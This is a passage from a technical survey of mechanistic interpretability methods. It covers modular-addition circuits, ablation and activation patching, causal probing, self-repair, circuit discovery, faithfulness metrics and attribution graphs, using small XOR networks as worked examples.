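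They grouped the units by frequency and studied each group as a whole. They prove that if each unit's input follows the simple formula above and its two phases are equal, the group's values form exactly the disc in the Pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. Neither case can produce the circle in the Clock algorithm.

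They then downloaded Models A and B from the original study and found a disc in both. In each model, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the group of units they examined. This is their strongest evidence, because Model B was the main example of a Clock network.

They also trained their own networks. The main text gives the total as 703 across four architectures, but the appendices give 703 for each architecture, which would make 2,812. The phases were distributed very similarly in networks with constant and ordinary attention, with a distance of 0.03 on a statistical measure of how far apart distributions are. Both distributions were 0.17 to 0.20 away from that of networks that receive the embeddings side by side, which mostly learned a torus.

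Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the older measures, gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance, and found that neither always separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. This is a fair criticism of using the measures to classify individual networks. But they also write that the two types are "very close to each other under all metrics", which their own results contradict. The distance between the two types was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetry, a difference their table describes as very strong.

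They also found that some first-layer units in the networks with ordinary attention respond partly to a + b itself, as we would expect if attention did some multiplication. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak nonlinear layer. A disc that explains 99 percent of the variance doesn't rule out such a contribution, which could be small but important, like that of the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

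Model B's disc is also compatible with its low gradient symmetry. The disc describes activations for the 3,481 possible inputs, while gradient symmetry measures how the network responds to small changes in the embeddings. Model B's Clock-like logits don't rule out a disc either, since the networks Yip and colleagues studied combine Pizza steps with logits close to the Clock formula.

#### Facts and levels of description

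Zhong and colleagues and McCracken and colleagues disagree mostly about what to call an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues use the word for the calculation on a single circle. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, and they cite Marr's levels to explain why earlier studies seemed to conflict. Both descriptions can be correct. Similarly, Networks A and B follow the same algorithm if we describe it as "check two conditions on the input bits and combine the results", but not if we specify the conditions.

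The general description is more useful for predicting how the number of circles grows with the modulus, while the specific one is more useful for predicting Model A's failures for certain differences between inputs when it has only one circle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also raise the factual question of whether trained networks multiply the embeddings and put the sum of the angles on a circle right after attention. Their results are good evidence that this pure form of Clock is rare at best, and that Model B is not an example of it. The evidence that both types of attention lead to the same computation is much weaker, given the differences in gradient symmetry and the units that respond to a + b. One test would be to remove the part of Model B's activations outside the disc and see whether its accuracy with one circle starts to depend on a − b.

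### A lookup table and a shared rule

Clock and Pizza give the same answers but assign them different logits. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two ways of adding modulo p that produce identical output probabilities. One is a lookup table that stores a separate list of p logits for each of the p² input pairs. The other stores a single list of p logits and uses it for every pair (a, b), reading the logit for answer c at position c − a − b, modulo p, so the correct answer's logit is always at position 0.

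Lžičař counts how many independent small changes each mechanism allows in its predictions. Adding the same number to every logit in a list has no effect on the probabilities, so each list allows p − 1 independent changes. The lookup table therefore allows p²(p − 1), and the shared rule only p − 1:

| Modulus | Lookup table | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (XOR) | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 4 |
| 59 | 201,898 | 58 |

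If the network used a lookup table for XOR, we could make it less confident about (0, 1) without affecting the other three inputs, but the same change would affect all four if it used the shared rule.

The count extends to other tasks in which a rule treats related inputs alike. It equals the number of groups of related input-answer combinations minus the number of groups of related inputs. For modular addition, shifting a and b can turn any input pair into any other, so there is one group of inputs. The combinations form p groups, one for each value of c − a − b, so the count is again p − 1. Adding unused or duplicate parameters doesn't change it.

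The result depends on which changes we allow. Lžičař trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and measured how their logits respond to small changes in the weights. For p = 5, the count was 100 when all the weights could change freely. For the same networks, it was 4 when Lžičař kept only the changes in predictions that the shared rule permits. It was also 4 for networks built to use that rule. Networks with random, untrained weights gave the same three numbers, so we can't tell from the counts whether an ordinary network has learned a rule or memorized a table.

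#### A test with a known answer

Lžičař also used compiled networks, whose weights come from a known program, to test whether comparing permitted changes can identify the right mechanism. Two programs detected the letter a followed by the letter b, one with a joint rule and the other by checking each letter separately and combining the results. The two programs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters.

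At four intermediate steps in these networks, the compiler specifies which two directions in the activations carry the relevant information. Lžičař measured how the logits change when an ablation removes both directions. The test was whether small, independent changes in the strength of two candidate directions could predict this effect on sequences that had not been used to fit the prediction. The error is a fraction of the size of the effect:

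| Pair of directions | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| The compiler's own pair | Essentially 0 |
| Best incorrect pair among the compiler's named directions | 0.67 to 0.69 |
| Best of 500 random pairs | 0.009 to 0.058 |

The correct pair ranked first every time, although some random pairs came close. The setting was favorable because the effect to be explained was defined using the compiler's information.

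Two negative controls show that the method can easily fail. At the final output of both programs, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. When Lžičař let the two directions in each pair mix, instead of only changing their strengths independently, at least 99.8 percent of the random pairs matched the compiler's pair in three of the four intermediate steps.

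## Removing and replacing internal activity

Networks C and D have identical activations, but we can distinguish them by intervening. If we force the OR unit to 0 on the input (0, 1), C's output changes from 1 to 0, while D's stays at 1 because its output unit doesn't take input from the OR unit.

Recordings can't show this difference because the units never vary independently. When the input changes from (0, 1) to (0, 0), the OR unit and the "x2 and not x1" unit both go from 1 to 0, so either could explain the change in the output. The intervention turns off one unit and leaves the other on, a combination that no input produces.

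### What to put in a component's place

An *ablation* removes a component's contribution, but the network still needs some number there. *Zero ablation* uses 0, *mean ablation* uses the component's average over a dataset, and *resample ablation* uses its value on another, randomly chosen input. This table shows how many of the four XOR inputs the networks get right when we ablate one unit for all of them (for resampling, the average over the four possible replacements):

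| Ablated unit | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR in C | 50% | 75% | 69% |
| OR in D | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "x1 and not x2" in C | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "x1 and not x2" in D | 75% | 75% | 69% |

All three methods identify which units each network uses, but they give different results for how much OR matters in C. When OR is set to 0, C's output unit never reaches its threshold. When OR is set to its mean of 0.75, the output unit still reaches its threshold whenever NAND is on, so C gets only (0, 0) wrong.

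The same choice arises in language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Here the right answer is Mary, the indirect object. One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. The usual measure is the *logit difference*, the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3 percent of them.

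Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a head outputs a name but removes the information about which name. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have removed too little, because one name appears twice in each and the average would preserve the information that a name is repeated.

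Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacement values on one scale. Take two inputs with opposite answers, on which a component has activations a and a′. If m is the midpoint between them, replacing a with the value v is a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the component's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its activations on the two inputs, and a dose of −1 sets it to its activation on the other input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for a true statement and 8 for a false version of it. Zero ablation on the true statement is then a dose of −9, far beyond the −1 that would reproduce the false statement's activation. For C's OR unit, comparing (0, 1) with (0, 0), zero ablation is a dose of −1 and mean ablation is a dose of only 0.5. The strength of a standard ablation therefore varies from one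 input to the next in ways the experimenter doesn't choose.

### Patching in both directions

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. For the sentence about John and Mary, a suitable second prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the drink to", where the answer is John. Researchers call the original prompt *clean* and the altered one *corrupted*. They run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations, then run it on the corrupted prompt for comparison. In a third run, they use the corrupted prompt again but replace, say, one attention head's output with the saved one. The normalized effect is

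recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference, Mary minus John, in that run. If it is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 after patching, the recovery is 4.5/6, or 75 percent. The value can also be negative or exceed 100 percent.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction *denoising*. It tests whether the clean activation is *sufficient* to restore the behavior. *Noising* instead puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, to test whether the clean activation is *necessary* to maintain the behavior. For noising, the normalized effect is the share of the logit difference lost, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

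The two directions can give opposite answers. Suppose a later component combines A and B, which are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run:

| The later component computes | Restoring only A or only B | Corrupting only A or only B |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Has no effect | Breaks the behavior |
| A OR B | Restores the behavior | Has no effect |

A denoising patch can leave the output unchanged even when the activity it restores contains relevant information. In the AND case, for example, restoring A has no effect while B is still off. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, incorrectly states that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

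A component that is sufficient to restore an answer may be only the last stage of a longer mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only that neuron's clean activation restores the answer, because the activation already includes the results of the earlier steps.

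Patching and ablation also measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simple model that the effect of a patch depends on the difference between a component's activations on the two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on its activation on one of them. The size of one effect does not bound the size of the other. If a component has activations of 5 and 4 on the two inputs and an outgoing weight of 1, a patch changes the next unit's sum by 1, while zero ablation changes it by 5 or 4, depending on the input.

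*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several tests. The evidence for an explanation is strong if patching restores the behavior, ablation stops it, a simplified substitute for the mechanism still produces it, and these results hold for new examples. Researchers can also compare each patched output with the output a proposed algorithm predicts for the same swap, which makes the test an interchange intervention.

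### Removing what a probe can read

Heads and neurons are convenient to patch, but a property such as part of speech may be spread over many of them. *Causal probing* uses a probe to decide what to change. If w is the direction a linear probe relies on, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · w) w

removes the part of the activation vector h that lies along it. Researchers then let the model continue from h′.

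Removing one linear probe's directions is rarely enough to stop another probe from predicting the same label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe, removed its directions, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They did this to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before the removals, it did so about 94 percent of the time.

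| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

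Removing directions related to part of speech did much more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's output depends on them. The large drop for grammatical relations is weaker evidence, because removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful. A probe could find the ends of phrases 83 percent of the time, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction at all. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

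They also checked whether removal had destroyed unrelated information by giving the model the correct labels back and retraining its output layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7 percent with the 45 parts of speech but reached only 73.8 percent with grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

#### Checking that the property is gone

Many researchers remove only one probe's direction, which *Refit the Probe* shows is a poor test of necessity. In small networks that tracked a running state through a sequence, a new probe trained after the removal was about as accurate as the original in nearly every case, so the removal had not erased the property.

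Network C gives an example. Setting its OR unit to 0 ruins its answers, but the value of OR is still available from the other three units:

OR = 1 − NAND + (x1 and not x2) + (x2 and not x1)

The damage therefore shows that C relies on that unit, not that it has lost all information about OR. In D, the same removal does no damage and OR remains just as readable.

*Refit the Probe* then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. On two of its tasks, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 percent. Removing up to 100 directions reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4 percent. A researcher who removed only one direction would have concluded that the networks barely used the information.

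Even repeated removal can leave usable information behind. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues used sentence pairs built so that two known features determined whether one sentence followed from the other. In one model, removing both features together changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. When they then removed the answer itself, a probe's accuracy at predicting the answer dropped by 37 points, but the model's own accuracy dropped by less than 2. A classifier can't keep giving correct answers if its input contains no information about them, so the linear removal must have missed information that the classifier could still use.

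Random removal was not a useful control here. These properties have only a few possible values, so the method removed few directions, and removing that few random directions from such a large representation never had any effect. Rozanova and colleagues instead kept only the directions found by the probes and removed everything else. This *mnestic* version tests whether those directions are sufficient, and its results fit the known structure of the task better.

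### Changing a property instead of removing it

A causal probe can also give a property a different value, which is called a *counterfactual* intervention. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", a researcher could change the model's encoding of the subject from singular to plural and see whether the model then assigns a higher probability to "lock" than to "locks".

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared both approaches on sentences of this kind in BERT. They trained separate probes to judge each intervention by two criteria. *Completeness* measures how closely the probe's prediction for the target property matches the intervention's goal. The goal is a near-certain prediction of "plural" for a counterfactual change and a 50–50 prediction for removal. *Selectivity* measures how little the prediction for another property changes,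 here whether the noun just before the verb ("keys") is singular or plural. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity.) Completeness (C) and selectivity (S) both range from 0 to 1, and *reliability* is their harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S).

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
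| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These are each method's best results in the final layer. INLP is the procedure Elazar and colleagues used. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary instead of removing the direction. That change alone raised completeness from 0.33 to 1.00. At most settings, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, although BERT's normal accuracy was 98.6 percent. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear counterfactual methods were the most reliable, so no method was best in every layer.

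The low scores for removal may partly come from how Canby and colleagues measured it. English has no subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the probes used to measure completeness were never trained on activations without grammatical number, and we can't be sure how they should respond to one. But the model's later layers were never trained on such activations either, which is a good reason to prefer counterfactual changes when the property has a natural alternative value.

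### When probes and interventions disagree

Some units in image classifiers are highly selective, meaning they respond much more to one class than to others, and linear probes rank them as the most important. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that ablating these units reduces performance only slightly, and sometimes not at all. In four standard image networks, a combination of selectivity and average activity predicted the drop better. This makes sense because a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, so a very selective unit that is seldom active may contribute little overall.

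In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in models trained on both text and images. They calculated the direction from each model's average image representation to its average text representation, then removed that direction while the model answered text-only questions.

In Chameleon-7B, probe accuracy for this direction was highest at the same layer where removing it hurt performance most. Removing it there lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about following directions but raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. The direction accounted for only 0.14 percent of the layer's activity after subtracting the mean, so here too a small share of the variance had a large effect on the output.

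BAGEL, another of the models, has separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them. In the understanding pathway, a probe that used only a single direction reached an accuracy of 0.73, well above probes that used random directions. But removing that direction, or sets of up to 32 directions, didn't harm performance on spatial tasks more than on control tasks. In the generation pathway, removing a single direction lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on control tasks. The researchers therefore couldn't rely on probe accuracy to locate a direction that controlled spatial reasoning.

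The intervention on BAGEL's generation pathway also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 53.6 points, so it affected much more than spatial reasoning. A negative result can come from a badly estimated direction. In the larger Chameleon-30B, when Zhang and colleagues estimated the direction from real images, removing it lowered spatial accuracy by 33.2 points more than control accuracy. Their earlier estimates, from the model's token embeddings or synthetic image tokens, had shown no such effect.

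### Activity the network never produces

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would cause. The output may then reflect circuits that play no part in normal operation. Patching is less risky than zero ablation because the new value comes from a real run, but that value may still conflict with the rest of the network's activity.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, checks for this automatically. It records each component's activations on ordinary inputs, calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far a patched activation a is from them:

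D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

This is a distance in units of the component's normal variation. By default, the library flags a component if D exceeds 2. It treats a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and as a possible false result otherwise.

The XOR networks show two gaps in this check. C's OR unit has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0.75, which gives a distance of 0, even though a threshold unit can never output 0.75. Setting the unit to 0 gives a distance of 1.7, also below the limit, because 0 is a normal value for this unit. But on the input (0, 1), setting it to 0 creates a combination of activations that no input produces.

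That abnormal combination also distinguishes C from D, so we can't simply discard every intervention that leaves the normal range. C's response shows how its parts are connected, but not that C would ever enter that state by itself. For a claim about normal behavior, it is safer to check that a second intervention, one that stays within the normal range, gives the same answer.

### Compensation after ablation

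In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues identified three *name mover heads*, which attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. Ablating all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, copied the name instead. The 5 percent drop therefore understates the role of the name mover heads, which normally contribute the most to the answer.

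This is often called *self-repair*. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which later components made up for about 70 percent of a lost contribution, so ablation showed only the remaining 30 percent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation isn't a response to damage. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later component always subtracts half of what the head adds, so together they contribute 1.5. Ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit difference falls by 1.5 instead of 3. The later component's contribution rises from −1.5 to 0, which looks like a repair, but the component is still subtracting half of what the head adds, which is now 0.

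They tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect. The researchers varied the dose λ to these neurons and measured the contribution E of components further on. If a component switched on only after damage, E would stay flat and then rise. If it followed a fixed rule like the one above, E would be close to a straight line:

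E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the dosed neurons. A component with a negative γ, called a *counterweight*, normally works against those neurons. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between with a typical error of 9 percent of each component's range.

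In the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that a fixed rule explains much of the apparent repair. But three heads remain unexplained, and the main experiments covered only one task and only components whose weights visibly promote or suppress words related to truth.

Under either explanation, one ablation is not enough to measure a component's importance. Wang and colleagues found the eight backup heads by repeating their search with the name movers already ablated. Testing several doses, as Ahmad and colleagues did, also shows whether the later components respond gradually or switch on.

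### Redundant and interacting components

Redundancy can hide a component's role even if no other component changes to compensate for its removal. Suppose we add a second copy of the "x2 and not x1" unit to network D, with the same outgoing weight. On the input (0, 1), the output unit receives a sum of 2. Ablating either copy leaves 1, still above the threshold of 0.5, so each copy looks unnecessary. Ablating both changes the answer. Patching either copy from (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0) turns the output on. We could therefore reveal the redundancy either by ablating the copies together or by both ablating and patching a single copy.

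Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show more generally what researchers can miss by patching one component at a time. Let a and b be the activations of two components, where b normally equals a and both are 0 on the clean input. Compare two possible formulas for the output:

y = a + b

y = a + b + a(b − a)

If we set a to 1, b also becomes 1, and both formulas give 2. If we set only b to 1, both formulas give 1. The extra term is zero in both cases, so no experiment on a single component can detect it. But if we set a to 1 and hold b at 0, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0.

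The number of such blind spots grows quickly. A formula with terms up to the third degree has 10 coefficients for two components and 56 for five. If each component affects the later ones linearly, patching them one at a time gives at most 7 independent constraints for two components and 16 for five. Connections in real models aren't exactly linear. Kadu and colleagues found no complete blind spots of this kind in 185 runs on three language models, but in 171 of them the predicted interaction showed up more than ten times as strongly (in mean square) when they patched both components together than when they patched them one at a time.

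They then tested whether this matters for the indirect-object task. They measured the effect of replacing a name mover's output before and after changing an earlier head that normally steers name movers away from the repeated name. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.6 percent of its typical size, and a repetition with 24 new prompts met the size criteria set in advance. For this pair of heads, the results of patching one at a time therefore largely hold when both are changed. Kadu and colleagues still treat the finding as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

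### The choice of inputs and metric

Patching detects only components whose activations differ between the two inputs. In network C, patching the OR unit from (0, 0) into (0, 1) changes the output, but patching the NAND unit has no effect because NAND is on for both inputs. When patching from (1, 1) into (0, 1), NAND changes the output and OR has no effect. Someone who used only one of these pairs would miss one of the two units.

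In the sentence about John and Mary, replacing the names while keeping the structure locates where the model represents the names. Changing the second "John" to "Alice", so that no name repeats, locates components that depend on the repetition. Neither change would reveal a component that only detects that the next word should be a name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model and more varied prompts for confirming an explanation.

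Elazar and colleagues' results also depended on the inputs. Removing information about the ends of phrases slightly improved BERT's predictions when the model could see every word. When the researchers hid the word it had to predict, as in BERT's training, removing the same information lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent.

The choice of metric can also change the conclusion. Accuracy misses any contribution too small to change the top answer, and attributes the whole change to whichever component finally flips it. Probability exaggerates effects near the point where the answer flips. Adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to it roughly independently. But it can also rise when a patch merely damages the model. On the corrupted prompt,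 the model gives John a much higher logit than Mary, so anything that disrupts this gap will seem to favor Mary. Looking at the two names' logits separately shows whether Mary's rose or only John's fell.

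## Tracing circuits in language models

Patching a component shows whether it affects an answer, but not which earlier components it depends on or which later ones use its output. To find out, researchers use *path patching*, which changes only what one component sends to another. They can then work backwards from the model's answer to put together a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that they propose carries out a task.

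### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to build one of the best-known circuits, for the sentence about John and Mary in GPT-2 small. They first looked for heads that directly affected the score of the right name, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
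| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about each word to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by a longer route, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
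| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its mean activation, the logit difference stayed at 87 percent of its original value. They also required that removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model have similar effects on both. A circuit without the backup heads could pass the first test but fail the second, because removing the name movers would ruin its answers but barely change the full model's.

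Different models can solve the same task with different circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites earlier findings that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit, while Pythia models of all sizes share another. The larger Pythia models need more components for the same method.

The paper then tests whether we can detect such differences without describing either algorithm. For each model, the researchers made variants by changing components outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then checked whether the model's representations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of another model. A score of 1 means that the two models couldn't be distinguished this way, and a score near 0 means that they nearly always could. The average was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within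 them. But making the variants requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, so a mistake in identifying the circuit would affect the comparison.

### Automated search and faithfulness scores

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated much of this work. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and layers of ordinary units, with edges from each node to the later nodes that use its output. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Their algorithm starts at the output and replaces what each edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions hardly change, the algorithm removes the edge permanently. On a task of completing a range of years with a later year, it kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

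This takes at least one run of the model per edge. *Attribution patching* is a faster approximation that uses the gradient, the rate at which the output metric m responds to small changes:

effect of patching an edge ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × ∂m/∂(activation)

One run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find gradients, are enough to score every edge.

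The approximation is poor when the response is far from linear. In the XOR networks, a slight change to an input bit never flips a hidden unit, so the gradient for every connection from the inputs is zero, even though patching in the opposite bit can change the answer. Researchers often average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted activations, which helps when the response is steep but smooth, but not when it is an exact step, as it is for the threshold units.

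After scoring the edges, researchers keep the strongest ones, ablate the rest and test whether the remaining circuit reproduces the behavior. A common *faithfulness* score is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the metric with only the circuit intact, m(M) is its value for the full model and m(∅) is its value with everything ablated.

Network C shows how much this score depends on the details. A search that patches only between (0, 0) and (0, 1) can't detect the NAND unit, so it would keep only the OR unit's connection to the output. Here are three ways to score that incomplete circuit, with accuracy as the metric:

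| Replacement for the discarded activations | Inputs tested | Accuracy of the circuit | Accuracy with everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | All four | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Mean | All four | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Activation on the other input of the pair | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Faithfulness also depends on the metric. With zero ablation, it is 0 percent when we measure accuracy and 50 percent when we measure the gap between the output unit's average sums for the two answers.

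In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores for published language-model circuits also changed depending on whether they ablated whole components or single edges, and on what they replaced the ablated parts with. A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and the test, so two circuits' scores are comparable only if researchers measured them in the same way.

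The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides such a common test. It covers four tasks, including indirect objects and arithmetic, and models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Instead of choosing one circuit size, it varies the share k of edges that a method may keep and computes two totals:

performance = ∫ f(C_k) dk

distance from the full model = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

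The two can disagree because f can exceed 1. For example, a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favor the right name more strongly than the full model does. An f above 1 is good if we want to find the components that help with the task, but bad if we want to know what the model does.

Gradient-based attribution and methods that train a mask to switch edges on or off did best at finding circuits. In a shared task based on the benchmark later that year, teams improved on these results by combining several methods and adding regularization. The benchmark also tests whether methods can locate a specific variable inside a model. Methods that learned from labeled examples did best on this test. Features from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking activations into interpretable parts, were no better than the raw coordinates of the activation vector.

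A high score should also be compared with a baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed a dead salmon apparently responding to social situations. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every finding against explicit alternatives, much as control tasks provide a baseline for probes.

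### How attribution graphs work

An attention head or a layer can do unrelated jobs on different prompts, so a circuit made of such parts is a coarse description. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a method that uses much smaller parts, called features. For one prompt and one output token, it produces an *attribution graph* of the features that contributed to the output and their effects on one another.

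The first step is to train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that imitates the model's layers of ordinary units. Its units are the *features*. A feature in layer l reads the residual stream x there and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc x_l)

ŷ_l = sum over layers j ≤ l of W_dec(j→l) a_j

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training makes ŷ close to the original layer's output while penalizing features for being active. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 language model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Researchers name each feature based on the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes.

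Replacing the original layers with the transcoder while keeping the attention heads produces a *replacement model*. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the remaining differences by adding an *error term* wherever the transcoder's output is wrong. They also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values in the original run. The corrected replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the direct effects between its features are linear. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

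A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct paths from s to t. The input to each feature, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming effects.

The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it based on estimates of how much each node influences the output along all paths. By default, this removes about 90 percent of the nodes and lowers the share of behavior the graph explains by about 20 percent. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

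The 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promoted features for the word's first letter, and these promoted "DAG".

#### Checking the graph in the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. They usually reverse the sign of a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, reversing the features for each word suppressed the features for its first letter.

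Across many pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation in the original model. One layer after a change, the replacement and original models responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The case studies are also a somewhat generous test, because the researchers typically changed several features at once, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect.

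The XOR networks show why such checks can still miss a different mechanism. The transcoder has to reproduce what a layer contributes to the rest of the network, not the activations of its individual units. In network A, the hidden layer contributes the sum OR + NAND to the output unit, and for all four inputs

OR + NAND = 1 + (x1 and not x2) + (x2 and not x1)

A replacement could therefore reproduce A perfectly with B's two hidden units and a constant. Training would favor this because, on average, 0.5 of B's units are active, compared with 1.5 of A's.

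We can test the feature "x1 and not x2" on the input (1, 0) by subtracting its contribution from A's hidden layer. The output unit's sum then drops from 2 to 1 and its answer changes to 0, as the graph predicts. The test succeeds even though A has no unit for this feature. A and the replacement differ only on unfamiliar inputs. For example, when both inputs are 0.6, A outputs 1 and the replacement outputs 0.

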